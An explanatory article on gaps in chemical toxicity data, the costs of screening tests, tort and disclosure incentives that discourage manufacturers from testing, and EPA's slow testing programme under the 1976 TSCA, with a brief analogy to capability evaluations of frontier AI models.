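# Chemical toxicity data gaps, the "no data, no market" reforms, and the testing of AI systems

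## What toxicity data are and what it means to lack them

Toxicity data are the results of tests that show whether a chemical harms people, animals or the environment, in what way, and at what dose. About 82,000 chemicals were in commerce in the United States in 2005, and companies were adding roughly 700 a year, according to the National Research Council's *Toxicity Testing for Assessment of Environmental Agents* (2006). Makers of drugs and pesticides must submit extensive tests before selling them. But US law mostly let companies sell ordinary industrial chemicals, such as solvents, dyes and flame retardants, without testing them, and for most of these nobody has published even a basic set of results. The main statute, the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA), lets the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) demand tests. The European Union went further in 2006 and made sale conditional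 on data, under the slogan "no data, no market". Artificial intelligence now raises a similar question about who has to find out what a new system can do before people use it, and what follows if nobody does.

### Hazard, exposure and risk

Hazard is the capacity of a substance to do harm. Exposure is how much of it people or wildlife come into contact with, how often, and whether they breathe it, swallow it or get it on their skin. Risk is the chance that the actual exposure causes harm. A strong poison inside a sealed reactor is a serious hazard but poses little risk, because contact with it is unlikely.

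Roe, Pease and colleagues (1997), writing for the Environmental Defense Fund, a US environmental group, describe hazard identification as the starting point, in which quick and fairly cheap tests give a first idea of which chemicals might be toxic and what kind of damage they might do. A second stage, dose-response assessment, relates the size of the dose to the frequency of the harm. For example, if a milligram a day over a lifetime causes cancer in one person in 10,000, and people typically take in a hundredth of a milligram a day, the risk is one in a million, assuming harm falls in proportion to dose. Using the same chemical in a household spray instead of a closed plant may raise exposure a thousandfold without changing the hazard.

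Hazard data alone cannot show whether a product is safe in use. EPA's *Data Collection and Development on High Production Volume (HPV) Chemicals* (2000), a notice about chemicals that companies make or import at a million pounds a year or more, treats test results as one input that the agency has to combine with information about exposure and uses. Exposure figures mean little without hazard data, and chemicals that lack hazard data often lack exposure figures too. As Roe and colleagues point out, hardly anyone monitors a substance that no test has flagged.

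### The screening battery and what it costs

The National Research Council sorts the ways of organising toxicity testing into batteries, tiers and tailored programmes. A battery is a fixed set of tests that every chemical in a group undergoes. In tiered testing, the early results decide which tests come next. In tailored testing, toxicologists choose tests based on what they already know about a substance's uses and likely effects. Real programmes mix the three. In an order to chemical companies, for example, EPA (2024) asks for standard mutation tests and makes a later rodent test depend on how rodents absorb and process the chemical in an earlier one.

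The usual yardstick for industrial chemicals is a battery, the Screening Information Data Set. Member countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of developed economies, agreed on it around 1990 as the minimum for a first look at a high-volume chemical. It has six parts:

- *Acute toxicity.* Laboratory staff give animals, preferably rats, a single dose and record the effects, usually deaths.
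- *Repeated-dose toxicity.* Rats receive the chemical day after day, commonly for 28 days, and pathologists then look for damage to their organs.
- *Reproductive and developmental toxicity.* These studies cover fertility, pregnancy and the health of the offspring.
- *Mutagenicity.* One test looks for gene mutations in bacteria, with and without added enzymes that imitate the body's own processing of the chemical. Another looks for damaged chromosomes in mammalian cells. Mutations matter partly as an early warning of cancer.
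- *Ecotoxicity.* Fish, water fleas and algae spend between one and four days in water that contains the chemical.
- *Environmental fate.* Chemists measure how light, water and microbes break the substance down and where it ends up. The part includes simple physical properties, such as whether the chemical dissolves more readily in a fatty solvent than in water, which bears on whether it builds up in living tissue.

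OECD guidance allows some flexibility in the battery. A sponsor can use results for a closely related chemical, or a calculated value instead of a measured one, if the answer is good enough for screening. A single rat study can cover both repeated-dose and reproductive effects. Dosing by mouth is the preferred route under the guidance for most substances, but Roe and colleagues object that workers and the public take in many chemicals mainly by breathing them.

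The best current data on test prices come from pesticide regulation, where the law requires companies to buy many of the same tests. The table gives average costs from EPA (2026), in 2025 prices.

| Test | Length of exposure | Average cost | In the screening battery? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acute oral toxicity, rat | One dose | $5,700 | Yes |
| Gene mutation in bacteria | A few days | $7,600 | Yes |
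| Chromosome damage in mammalian cells | Hours to days | $41,000 | Yes |
| Ready biodegradability | About four weeks | $12,300 | Yes |
| Acute toxicity, freshwater fish | 96 hours | $18,200 | Yes |
| Acute toxicity, water fleas | 48 hours | $27,700 | Yes |
| Toxicity to algae | Up to 72 hours | $20,600 | Yes |
| Repeated oral dosing, rodent | 90 days | $225,100 | Yes, though 28 days will do |
| Prenatal development, rat | Pregnancy | $166,800 | Yes |
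| Reproduction over several generations, rat | At least two generations | $560,400 | No, a shorter screen will do |
| Chronic oral toxicity, dog | A year or more | $1,079,900 | No |
| Cancer, rat and mouse | About two years | $2,300,400 | No |

The nine tests marked "yes" cost $525,000 in total, and five basic physical measurements (melting point, boiling point, vapour pressure, solubility and the fat-to-water ratio) add about $54,000. The two longer animal studies account for most of the cost. Without them, a company could learn whether its product damages genes, kills fish or persists in rivers for less than $200,000.

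These figures are rough. EPA's *Cost Estimates of Studies Required for Pesticide Registration* explains that the agency got them from independent laboratories, adjusts them each year for inflation, and expects actual costs to vary. European prices look much lower. *Practical considerations before testing*, guidance from the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) that draws on a 2015 survey, puts the acute oral test at €1,486, the bacterial mutation test at €3,465 and the biodegradability test at €3,705, between a quarter and a half of the American figures. For the whole battery, the Environmental Defense Fund's *Industry to Test 2,800 Major Chemicals for Health, Environmental Effects* records an older estimate by US industry, which expected to pay $500 million to $700 million to screen 2,800 chemicals, or $180,000 to $250,000 each. That estimate uses late-1990s prices, and companies could count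 existing studies and use the cheaper combined rat test, so it does not really contradict the half-million above. A fair estimate for screening one chemical with no existing data is a few hundred thousand dollars.

Long-term tests cost far more. In the standard cancer study, or bioassay, researchers dose rats and mice for about two years, most of a rodent's life, and pathologists then examine the tissues for tumours. The research non-profit HESI gives a low-end estimate of three years, 600 animals and $2 million to $4 million. The US National Toxicology Program gave the same price range in 1996, so the nominal price has barely changed in thirty years, and the test has probably become cheaper after inflation. A company that starts a bioassay when it launches a product will have sold that product for three years before it sees the result. EPA's estimate for the combined chronic and cancer study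 of inhalable fibres is higher, at $5.3 million.

The screening battery falls far short of a full assessment. Applegate and Baer (2006), in *Strategies for Closing the Chemical Data Gap*, stress that it only identifies hazards. It is adequate for deciding which chemicals deserve attention first, but not for the quantified risk assessment that industry demands before it accepts a regulation.

### What testing can settle and what it cannot

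Even the full set of tests leaves questions open, and the law has often treated all open questions alike. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner argues in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997) that this is a mistake. She separates "preventable" uncertainty, which persists because nobody has made a reasonable investment in research, from "trans-scientific" uncertainty, which no feasible experiment can remove. She takes the second term from the physicist Alvin Weinberg, who coined it in 1972 for questions that can be stated in scientific terms but cannot be answered by science.

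She takes an example from another legal scholar, Thomas McGarity. A regulator wants to be 95 per cent sure that a chemical, at the dose people receive, causes cancer in fewer than one animal in a million. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that none of *n* exposed animals gets cancer from the chemical is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a result of no cancers to rule out a rate of one in a million, that chance must fall to 5 per cent, which requires about three million animals (as a rule of thumb, *n* is three divided by *p*). Rodents also get tumours for other reasons, so the experimenter needs another three million unexposed animals for comparison. The experimenter would have to feed and house all six million for 18 to 24 months.

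By the same arithmetic, if all 50 exposed animals in a study of ordinary size stay healthy, the result rules out only cancer rates above about 6 per cent. Laboratories compensate by giving animals far larger doses than people receive, then estimating the effects of smaller doses from the results. These estimates rely on the assumption, also used in the milligram example above, that harm shrinks in proportion to dose. No affordable experiment can check that assumption at very low doses.

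Wagner names other limits of the same kind. Researchers cannot ethically test toxicity on people deliberately, so they have to judge how closely rats resemble humans, which is especially doubtful for birth defects. Studies of exposed workers help, but the groups are often small, and habits such as smoking make the results harder to interpret. For example, asbestos and tobacco together raise cancer risk far more than their separate effects would suggest.

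None of this excuses the absence of basic tests. In 1984 the National Research Council identified 33 laboratory tests that together give a rough idea of a chemical's danger to health, and thought that 11 might be enough where exposure was limited. Wagner concedes that the results are accurate only to within several orders of magnitude, but that is still enough to tell a probable carcinogen from a substance of little concern. She divides preventable uncertainty into minimal uncertainty, which one or a few short laboratory tests would remove, and comprehensive uncertainty, which calls for a long series of studies. She allows that no testing at all might be the reasonable minimum in an extreme case, such as a chemical that no more than fifty people will ever encounter.

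Her boundary depends on what counts as "reasonable", and so on money and time as well as science. The six-million-rodent experiment is possible in principle but absurd. People could disagree about many cases between that and a $7,600 test on bacteria, such as a two-year bioassay for a chemical with modest sales. The distinction works best at the two extremes, and missing tests are hardest to defend when they are cheap.

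### Data gaps and strategic ignorance

A data gap is a lack of the test results needed to judge whether a product is dangerous. Whether a gap exists depends on the judgement someone has to make. For example, a chemical with results from a full set of screening tests has no gap if the task is to rank it against other chemicals, but may have a large one if the task is to set a limit on its concentration in factory air. A National Academies committee that surveyed chemicals for its 1984 report first worked out which tests each substance needed, based on its type and the settings in which people were exposed to it. The committee then compared the existing studies with reference protocols to judge whether they were adequate.

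Applegate and Baer also attribute gaps to several causes: tests that nobody has run, tests that laboratories ran badly or by outdated methods, basic science that does not yet exist (how mixtures of chemicals act together, for instance), and results that companies keep secret. They include secret results, even though the company knows the answer, because for most purposes "secret data might as well not exist". Roe and colleagues took the same view and counted only public studies. They also noted that the lack of a test is evidence of ignorance, not evidence that a chemical is harmful or safe.

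Strategic ignorance is a choice not to find out about a risk because knowing would leave the chooser worse off than not knowing. Wagner thinks it is common among chemical makers, mainly because a bad test result can become evidence in a lawsuit. A firm may also fail to test through neglect, without anyone deciding not to. She cites a study of nine companies by George Eads and Peter Reuter, who found that design work passed through many separate divisions, so managers could wrongly assume that someone else had done the safety testing. Trans-scientific uncertainty differs from both because even the most conscientious manufacturer cannot remove it.

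Strategic and negligent gaps look the same from outside, because the file is empty in both cases, but they need different remedies. A firm that has merely overlooked a test may run it once the law or its own management makes somebody responsible. A firm that prefers not to know will keep avoiding the answer until its incentives change. Wagner claims too much in reading the scarcity of tests as confirmation that manufacturers choose ignorance, because neglect would produce the same scarcity. The 1984 survey also found that chemicals with sales above a million pounds a year had been tested no more than those below it, which is evidence against the more innocent explanation that firms sensibly save their testing money for the products that matter most.

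### Frontier models and capability evaluations

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. Developers train such models on very large amounts of data and cannot tell from a model's design what it will be able to do, so someone has to test it. A capability evaluation is a test of what a model can do, and the evaluations discussed here mainly test for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer systems or helping a novice make a biological weapon. A dangerous capability resembles a hazard in toxicology, and the risk also depends on who can use the model and under what safeguards. The analogy is loose because a model may do much better when given different instructions or tools, while a compound's toxicity is the same whoever tests it. The comparison is still useful because in both cases the producer knows the product best, pays for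 the tests and may be hurt by a bad result, while much of the harm would fall on other people. There is also half a century of experience with trying to get chemical producers to test. Governments have tried, or scholars have proposed, voluntary testing programmes, government test orders, a ban on the sale of untested products, ownership rights in safety data, legal presumptions against products that nobody tested, and privileges or safe harbours for firms that test.

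## Why a manufacturer can gain by not testing

A chemical company saves money by not testing its product. It may also avoid lawsuits under American tort law, the rules that let injured people sue for compensation. Wagner made this argument in 1997 and calls its two halves "immunity for ignorance" and "penalty for knowledge".

### Immunity for ignorance

A person who blames a chemical for her illness has to persuade the court that the chemical more likely than not caused it. Courts differ over how much scientific evidence this takes, and some insist on studies of disease in groups of exposed people (epidemiology). But as Wagner reads the cases, every court wants at least some research showing that the chemical can cause an injury like the plaintiff's. If nobody has tested the chemical, the plaintiff has no such research to present and may well lose before trial.

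She could in principle commission the research herself, but a cancer study in rodents costs millions of dollars, and the legal deadline for suing may pass before anyone could finish a study of exposed people. She may not know what the product contains, because manufacturers can protect its composition as a trade secret. The legal scholar Mary Lyndon pointed out in 1993 that this is circular, because nobody studies a chemical whose identity is secret, so nobody finds it toxic. Government laboratories fill few of the gaps. By 1987 federal agencies had nominated 594 substances for animal cancer tests and the government had tested 308 of them, with each test taking six to eight years.

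The argument applies to latent harms, which appear years after exposure and have many possible causes. The cause of an acid burn is easy to show, and a few diseases are so rare and so closely tied to one substance that the diagnosis identifies the cause. Most cancers and birth defects are harder to trace. For these, Wagner objects that courts make the victim bear the burden of every scientific uncertainty, including preventable ones.

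### Penalty for knowledge

A bad test result gives plaintiffs evidence they lacked. If the firm keeps selling the product, the plaintiffs' lawyers will also call the firm reckless and ask for punitive damages, which a court adds to compensation to punish the firm.

A good test result gives the firm only limited protection in court. Some courts accept a "state-of-the-art" defence, under which a manufacturer is not liable for hazards discovered later if it did all the research that was scientifically possible at the time. Other courts reject it, and plaintiffs can usually choose where to sue. If a jury decides that the testing fell even slightly short, the firm loses the defence, and the plaintiff can still use any adverse finding against it. Studies started after the first lawsuits help even less, because people tend to see them as biased.

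Regulators can strengthen the incentive not to test. A firm that reports a worrying result may have to run further tests or accept limits on sales, while a firm with nothing to report usually escapes attention. Wagner (2004), in *Commons Ignorance*, argues that the problem extends to environmental law in general. Most statutes, she writes, excuse companies from studying the effects of their own pollution and products, and regulators are more likely to respond to bad news with fines and restrictions than with rewards. When a lot of money is at stake, companies also pay to discredit other people's research.

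### Buyers and rivals

Wagner thinks that customers seldom pay more for tested chemicals, because they assume most products are safe and cannot easily tell a tested one from an untested one. Harm to any one buyer is unlikely, may take decades to appear, and is hard to trace to the seller. A test that finds no harm therefore adds little to sales, while one that finds harm can ruin them. She relies on Lyndon's *Information Economics and Chemical Toxicity* (1989), which analysed the market's failure to produce safety data and described such data as "negative features of chemical products".

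Competitors further weaken the incentive to test. If five firms make the same solvent and one publishes tests that cost half a million dollars, the other four can cite the results without paying, unless the law makes them contribute. Each firm would therefore rather wait for another to go first. Managers also have personal reasons to wait. James Henderson, a scholar of product liability, observed that a manager who puts off a safety decision can expect to get credit for the short-term savings and to have moved to a different job by the time the harm appears.

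### A worked example

Suppose that a firm is about to launch a new chemical, on these terms:

- Selling the chemical earns the firm 20.
- The chance that the chemical is harmful is 0.1.
- A harmful chemical does 100 of harm.
- A test costs 2 and shows for certain whether the chemical is harmful.
- Victims of a harmful chemical recover their losses with probability 0.05 if there is no test, and 0.8 if there is one.

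If one unit is $100,000, the test costs $200,000, which is within the range of estimates for screening one chemical. The table shows what the firm and society can expect from each choice.

| Choice | Firm | Society |
|---|---|---|
| Sell without testing | 19.5 | 10 |
| Test, and withdraw the chemical if it is harmful | 16 | 16 |
| Test, and sell whatever the result | 10 | 8 |

A firm that sells without testing earns 20 and expects to pay 0.1 × 0.05 × 100 = 0.5 in damages, which leaves 19.5. A firm that tests withdraws the chemical if it is harmful, because selling it would earn 20 and cost an expected 80 in damages. It therefore earns 20 only in the nine cases out of ten where the chemical is harmless, for an average of 18, or 16 after paying for the test. The firm gains 3.5 by not testing.

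The figures for society count all the harm, whoever pays for it. They exclude damages because these only move money from the firm to its victims. An untested sale produces 20 of profit and 10 of expected harm, so society gains 10, compared with 16 if the firm tests. Victims bear 9.5 of the expected harm from an untested sale without compensation.

Even if the test were free, the firm would expect to earn 18 by testing and 19.5 by not testing. A firm that unknowingly sells a harmful chemical makes 20 and expects to pay 5, and it would lose that profit of 15 if it learned the truth. Since the chance of a bad result is one in ten, even a free test would lower the firm's expected profit by 1.5.

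The most important number is the 0.05 chance that victims of an untested chemical recover. If that chance is *q*, an untested sale earns the firm 20 − 10*q*, which falls below the 16 it earns by testing once *q* is above 0.4. At *q* = 1, an untested sale would earn the firm 10, the same as society, and the firm would choose to test. A remedy that works through compensation has to raise either *q* or the size of the awards. Wagner's proposal to penalise firms that skip basic tests is one attempt to do this. The 0.8 could be much lower without changing the result, because selling a chemical the firm knows to be harmful is unprofitable at any chance of recovery above 0.2. If a bad result stayed secret and left the chance at 0.05, the firm would sell anyway, and the 2 it spent on the test would be wasted.

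A manufacturer has a stronger incentive not to test a product it suspects is harmful. If the chance of harm is 0.5 instead of 0.1, the manufacturer gains 9.5 by not testing and society loses 38.

The example simplifies in several ways, and most of them matter less than the recovery rate:

- *Redesign.* The firm can only sell or withdraw. If it could replace a harmful chemical with a safe one that earned the full 20, testing would yield 18, which is still too little.
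- *Price.* A clean result does not raise the price. For testing to pay, it would have to raise the firm's profit by about a fifth.
- *Delay.* Damages fall due at once. If they came twenty years later and the firm discounted the future at 5 per cent a year, the expected 0.5 would shrink to about 0.2, and the firm would have even less reason to test.
- *Accuracy.* The test never errs. False alarms would make testing less attractive to the firm, and to society too.

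Nobody has measured the recovery rates for untested and tested chemicals, but a rate of 0.05 is not absurdly low. Wagner cites a 1991 study of accidental injuries in the United States in which only about 2 per cent of victims sued, although many of those accidents were probably nobody else's fault.

### Models of liability and disclosure

Economists had studied parts of this problem before Wagner. In *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, Shavell (1992) asked which legal rules lead people to find out how dangerous their activities are. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Because it bears the full cost of guessing wrong, it buys information whenever the value to society justifies the price. This corresponds to *q* = 1 in the example.

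Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if it behaved unreasonably, which depends heavily on what the court takes the firm to have known. Suppose the court looks at what the firm actually knew. A firm that has not tested its chemical expects 10 of harm and 20 of profit, so selling is reasonable, and the firm owes nothing and keeps the whole 20. If it tests, selling a chemical it finds harmful would be unreasonable, so it expects to earn only 16, or 18 if the test were free. Shavell concluded that under such a rule information can have negative value for the firm, which may then refuse it "no matter how cheaply it can be done". The result reverses if the court asks what the firm should have known. Testing would cost 2 and, on average, prevent 10 of harm and reduce profit from sales by 2, so a reasonable firm would have tested, and a firm that did not has to pay for the harm.

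Wagner objects that the result for strict liability assumes that victims can prove causation without the firm's data. Strict liability spares them from proving fault, but not causation. She denies that the model describes toxic chemicals, though she doesn't dispute its mathematics, and she seems to be right about latent harms. She makes a similar point about proportional liability, a proposal to award damages according to the probability that a product caused the disease. Without tests, a court has little basis for estimating that probability, so proportional awards might even increase the advantage of not testing.

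A law that requires firms to publish their test results can discourage them from testing. *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1985), by Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite, considers a seller who can test a product in private. If publication is voluntary, buyers suspect that a silent seller is hiding a bad result, so he may as well test and publish. But if the law requires him to publish every result, buyers take his silence to mean that he has not tested, so he can skip the test without arousing that suspicion.

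Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, find a related trade-off. For any given amount of knowledge, mandatory disclosure is better because buyers can use the information. But firms learn more when they can hide bad results, and the additional knowledge may be worth more than the disclosure given up. Take the example without any liability, and suppose that publishing a clean result lets the firm earn 4 more. The firm earns 20 if it sells without testing. If it may hide a bad result, it earns 0.9 × 24 + 0.1 × 20 − 2 = 21.6 by testing, so it tests. If it has to publish, and loses all its sales when the result is bad, it earns 0.9 × 24 − 2 = 19.6 by testing, so it does not test. This example assumes that buyers do not become suspicious when a firm publishes nothing. More testing is not always better, since the firm that may hide a bad result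 still sells the chemical after learning that it is harmful.

According to Polinsky and Shavell, the trade-off persists under negligence but disappears under strict liability, because buyers who expect full compensation have no reason to care about the risk. Wagner's objection applies here too, since victims of latent harm cannot count on compensation. The disclosure models probably matter less for industrial chemicals than for consumer goods, because a firm gains little from a favorable test result that few customers will pay for.

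*Liability Design with Information Acquisition* (Poggi and Strulovici, 2020) studies penalties that depend on the evidence a firm had gathered before an accident. Firms in its model investigate less than they should because they cannot pay for all the damage they might do, but those that suspect more danger investigate more. In the worked example, a firm that suspects more danger has less reason to test, because it pays only if victims can trace the damage to its product, whereas the paper's penalties follow from the damage itself. When *q* = 1, a more suspicious firm in the example also has more reason to test.

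### Reputation, insurance and the duty to test

A firm might test to protect its reputation even if the courts give it no reason to. Economists have found that reputation can often make up for missing information about safety, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insuring AI developers. But the effect weakens as the number of competitors grows or their products become more alike, and many industrial chemicals are commodities that several firms sell. The effect also depends on someone eventually connecting the product with the harm, which is unlikely if nobody has tested the product.

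Wagner considers the chemical company Monsanto as a possible exception. A study from the early 1980s praised its attention to safety, and its chief executive said that it led in testing and did not need regulators to make it test. Yet Monsanto later objected when EPA required two screening tests on several of its chemicals, at an estimated cost of $200,000 to $328,000 per chemical. The objection suggests that Monsanto was not already running those tests by choice, though it does not prove that the company had neglected testing.

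Courts have also held that manufacturers have a legal duty to test. A federal appeals court did so in 1973 in *Borel v. Fibreboard*, a leading asbestos case, and other courts have said that the amount of testing should match the danger. A chemical company that runs no tests therefore probably breaches its duty. But the victim must still show that the product made her ill, and she needs the missing tests to do that. The duty works better for mechanical defects, because the cause of an injury is much easier to establish. Two of the cases that Wagner cites concerned such defects, one in a truck part and the other in the tubing of a heart catheter.

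Insurers could refuse to cover untested products or charge more for them, but in the worked example they would have little reason to. The insurer of an untested chemical expects to pay out 0.5, so it could offer a firm that tests a discount of at most 0.5, while the test alone costs 2. An insurer that feared a disaster on the scale of asbestos might charge much more to a firm that had not tested. But because it would be afraid of proof of harm emerging later, it would also be wary of a client whose own laboratory was producing that proof. The evidence on liability in general is also mixed. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites studies in which greater liability did little or nothing for product safety.

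### Juries that punished poor testing

The most serious challenge to Wagner's account comes from juries that awarded large sums despite weak evidence of causation. Parents sued Merrell Dow, claiming that Bendectin, its drug for nausea in pregnancy, had caused birth defects. Scientists came to believe that the drug was at most a weak cause. But Merrell had done little safety research, all of it after the drug went on sale, and its earlier products included thalidomide, which had caused severe birth defects. In 1991 a Texas jury in the *Havner* case awarded $3.75 million in compensation and $30 million in punitive damages, which the judge cut to $15 million. In later interviews, jurors said they had spent more time on Merrell's scientific misconduct than on any other evidence.

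Breast implant manufacturers also did not study many of their product's hazards in the 24 years they sold it before federal regulation began in 1988. In *Hopkins v. Dow Corning*, a jury awarded an implant recipient $840,000 in compensation and $6.5 million in punitive damages, and an appeals court upheld the award in 1994. Two-thirds of the verdicts for implant plaintiffs included punitive damages.

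Wagner suggests that these juries set aside the causation rule because the manufacturer's failure to test had left the plaintiff without evidence. Experiments with mock juries offer some support for this. Jurors who heard only the evidence on causation sided with the plaintiff less often than those who also heard about the company's negligence. Some judges may have reasoned the same way. In *Elam v. Alcolac* (1988), a Missouri court excused gaps in the neighbours' proof that a chemical plant had made them ill, because the company had failed to record the plant's toxic releases.

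If such verdicts were predictable, they could change the firm's decision. If victims of an untested chemical still recovered only 5 per cent of the time, testing would save the firm money only if each successful claim brought more than eight times the actual loss. The original award in *Havner* was nine times the compensation, and the award in *Hopkins* was nearly nine times. The judge later reduced the *Havner* award to five times the compensation, which would not be enough.

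In practice the threat was weaker than these multiples imply. The Texas Supreme Court overturned the *Havner* award in 1997 because the evidence of causation was inadequate. The *Hopkins* jury had heard that Dow Corning ignored known problems, so another manufacturer could conclude from the verdict either that it should test more or that it should avoid learning about problems. Drugs and implants are unusual because patients generally know which product they used. A worker who has breathed a dozen solvents over thirty years would find it harder to get such a case before a jury.

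### Indirect evidence

Wagner concedes that nobody can prove that tort rules cause manufacturers to avoid learning about their products. She studied 43 chemicals whose releases companies had to report to the government. For most of them, patents that mentioned the chemical outnumbered toxicity studies by between ten and a thousand to one. The correlation between patents and long-term animal studies was 0.09, close to zero. So companies were finding new uses for these chemicals without a matching effort to learn about their dangers. This is consistent with her account, but also with neglect, or with firms each waiting for another to pay for the tests.

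Wagner also found a correlation of 0.94 between the number of epidemiological studies of a chemical and the number of court opinions about injuries from it, which she takes as stronger evidence that research attracts lawsuits. The Bendectin litigation supports her, since filings rose after a 1979 study suggested a link with birth defects. But lawsuits also attract research. Joseph Sanders, who studied that litigation closely, observed that the many claims made the drug a fashionable subject for scientists and their funders. Wagner found no correlation between lawsuits and long-term animal studies, which she calls puzzling. This result fits her argument poorly, because animal studies are the tests that a manufacturer can run before selling a chemical.

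Between 1975 and 1980, Johnson & Johnson received 150 of the more serious complaints about its tampons, but by the time of a later trial it had not studied whether tampons had anything to do with vaginal infection. Government scientists needed only three to four weeks for the study that identified the bacterium behind toxic shock syndrome, a sometimes fatal illness linked to tampon use. This is an almost clear-cut case of preventable ignorance. But case histories like this one come from lawsuits that plaintiffs thought worth bringing, so they may not be typical of the industry.

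In several other well-known cases, companies concealed what they knew rather than choosing ignorance. Asbestos manufacturers paid for animal studies in the 1930s on the condition that they could control publication, and Dow Corning left out the bad findings when it released a study of implants in dogs. Wagner replies that these firms' ruinous losses taught other companies not to do the research at all. That is plausible but hard to check, because outsiders can't tell whether a company kept its tests secret or never ran them. Researchers also can't compare states with different rules, because for more than a century courts in every state have required plaintiffs to bring some scientific evidence of causation.

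## How the 1976 Toxic Substances Control Act handled untested chemicals

Tort law gave manufacturers a reason not to test, so any pressure to test had to come from regulators. In 1976, Congress declared in TSCA's statement of policy that developing safety data "should be the responsibility of those who manufacture and those who process" chemicals. But under the rest of the Act, a company had to test only after EPA had made a case for testing its particular chemical, and EPA usually had to do so without data.

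The Act treated old and new chemicals differently. About 62,000 chemicals were already in commerce when EPA began its reviews in 1979, and companies could go on selling them unreviewed. EPA could review them but had no general duty or deadline to do so. By 2005 it had reviewed about 2 per cent of them, according to *Chemical Regulation* (2005), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. Anyone who wanted to make a chemical not yet on EPA's inventory had to notify the agency first.

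### Test rules for existing chemicals

Section 4 let EPA require tests on an existing chemical only by issuing a regulation, known as a test rule, after publishing a proposal and considering comments. EPA first had to make three findings:

- Either the chemical "may present an unreasonable risk" to health or the environment, or companies make it in substantial quantities and there is or may be substantial exposure to it.
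- Existing data are not enough to determine or predict its effects.
- Testing is necessary to get the missing data.

A company could challenge the rule in a federal appeals court, which had to strike it down unless substantial evidence in EPA's record supported it.

The first finding, that a chemical may be dangerous, is hard to make without the data that testing would provide. Denison (2015), a scientist at the Environmental Defense Fund, calls this a Catch-22 in *TSCA reform legislation*. Denison sees a similar problem in the alternative finding, which is based on exposure. A potent carcinogen can do harm at a level of exposure that would be trivial for a weak one, so nobody can say what counts as "substantial" for a chemical of unknown toxicity. EPA had to set general thresholds instead.

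### The D.C. Circuit's reading of "may present"

The importance of the circularity depended on how much evidence the word "may" required. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, addressed that question in *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. US Environmental Protection Agency* (1988), in an opinion by Wald. The case concerned 2-ethylhexanoic acid (EHA), a liquid that companies use up in making metal soaps and other industrial products, so consumers never touch it. But about 400 workers at roughly a hundred plants handled 20 to 25 million pounds of it a year. EPA wanted three animal studies. To justify them, it cited earlier experiments in which EHA had harmed animal fetuses and livers, though it acknowledged that the experiments were flawed. It also cited EHA's resemblance to valproic acid, which damages embryos.

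The trade association and four manufacturers argued that EPA had to show that an unreasonable risk was more likely than not. They also argued that EPA needed direct evidence of exposure if companies disputed it, and that rare, brief contact could never justify a test. The court rejected all three arguments. It held that EPA needs only a "more-than-theoretical basis" for suspecting that people are exposed and that the chemical is toxic enough, at that exposure, to pose an unreasonable risk. EPA may infer exposure from how companies make and use the chemical.

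Chief Judge Wald relied partly on the structure of the Act. To restrict a chemical under section 6, EPA had to find that it "presents or will present" an unreasonable risk, a standard that much of its asbestos ban failed to meet in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991). Wald reasoned that "may present" had to mean something less. The House committee that wrote an early version of the bill had also noticed the circularity, reasoning that if EPA could already show that a chemical was dangerous, it should regulate the chemical instead of asking for more tests. The committee also ruled out test rules based on "mere conjecture or speculation", and the court left EPA to choose a standard between these extremes.

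EPA estimated that a spill could expose a worker to 60 milligrams of EHA per kilogram of body weight. The animals in the earlier studies had received 10 to 30 times as much, and in one study 71.1 per cent of the exposed group showed fetal toxicity, against 4.4 per cent of the controls. Such results cannot show what the lower dose would do. But Wald observed that if EPA had needed studies at realistic doses before it could require testing, it would have had to pay for them itself or wait for someone to publish them.

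The manufacturers had a reasonable point that testing a chemical hardly anyone encounters costs money, uses animals, and protects few people. In an earlier case about a chemical made in enclosed equipment, another appeals court thought the question of exposure was close and sent the rule back to EPA. For EHA, however, the industry's evidence was weak. Its consultant surveyed company managers about glove use without visiting any plants, and told them their answers would go into comments on EPA's proposal. Even so, a quarter of the respondents reported occasional skin contact, and a fifth did not check whether workers wore gloves.

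The ruling made section 4 easier to use, but mainly for chemicals that someone had already studied. EPA had several experiments on EHA and a well-known related chemical to compare it with. For a chemical with neither, EPA would have had little basis for suspecting a risk, so it was still hard to require testing on grounds of risk from a firm that had never run a study. The court held only that EPA's reading was permissible, and did not decide whether the stricter reading might be too.

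EPA could avoid the problem for chemicals with high production and exposure. In 1990 the Fifth Circuit reviewed a test rule for cumene, an industrial chemical, that EPA had based entirely on the exposure finding. Judge Garwood noted that EPA did not have to find any unreasonable risk on this basis. The court generally upheld the rule, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Chemical Mfrs. Ass'n v. EPA* (1990), though it rejected EPA's finding that cumene would enter water. The wording of section 4 therefore cannot fully explain why EPA required so little testing.

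### What the testing programme produced

Delay was a large part of the problem. A committee of scientists from several federal agencies recommended chemicals for testing, and EPA had a year to propose a rule or explain why it would not. The committee recommended EHA in May 1984. EPA issued the final rule in November 1986 and received the last results in June 1988. Getting the data took four years, although the rule allowed only 18 months for the tests. That was fast for the programme. In an early review, GAO found that EPA had not yet required tests on any of the 38 chemicals or groups the committee had recommended, and that EPA expected a final rule to take about five years.

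By the end of fiscal year 1989, thirteen years after TSCA became law, EPA had complete test data for six chemicals, according to GAO's *EPA's Chemical Testing Program Has Made Little Progress* (1990). GAO's *Toxic Substances* (1990) found that EPA took more than two years on average to finalize a proposed rule. EPA responded that it lacked the staff and money to finish rules in a reasonable time.

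More results soon arrived, but EPA did little with them. GAO's *Toxic Substances* (1991) reported that EPA had required testing of 161 chemicals by September 1990 and that 22 had complete results by that June. EPA had evaluated 13 of the 22 and judged three to be dangerous. Two of the three caused birth defects, and workers' exposure to both exceeded safe levels. One of these two, a chemical used to make nylon, affected an estimated 839,000 workers. EPA regulated none of the three, because it judged their risks not significant or unreasonable, though it had no criteria for defining either term.

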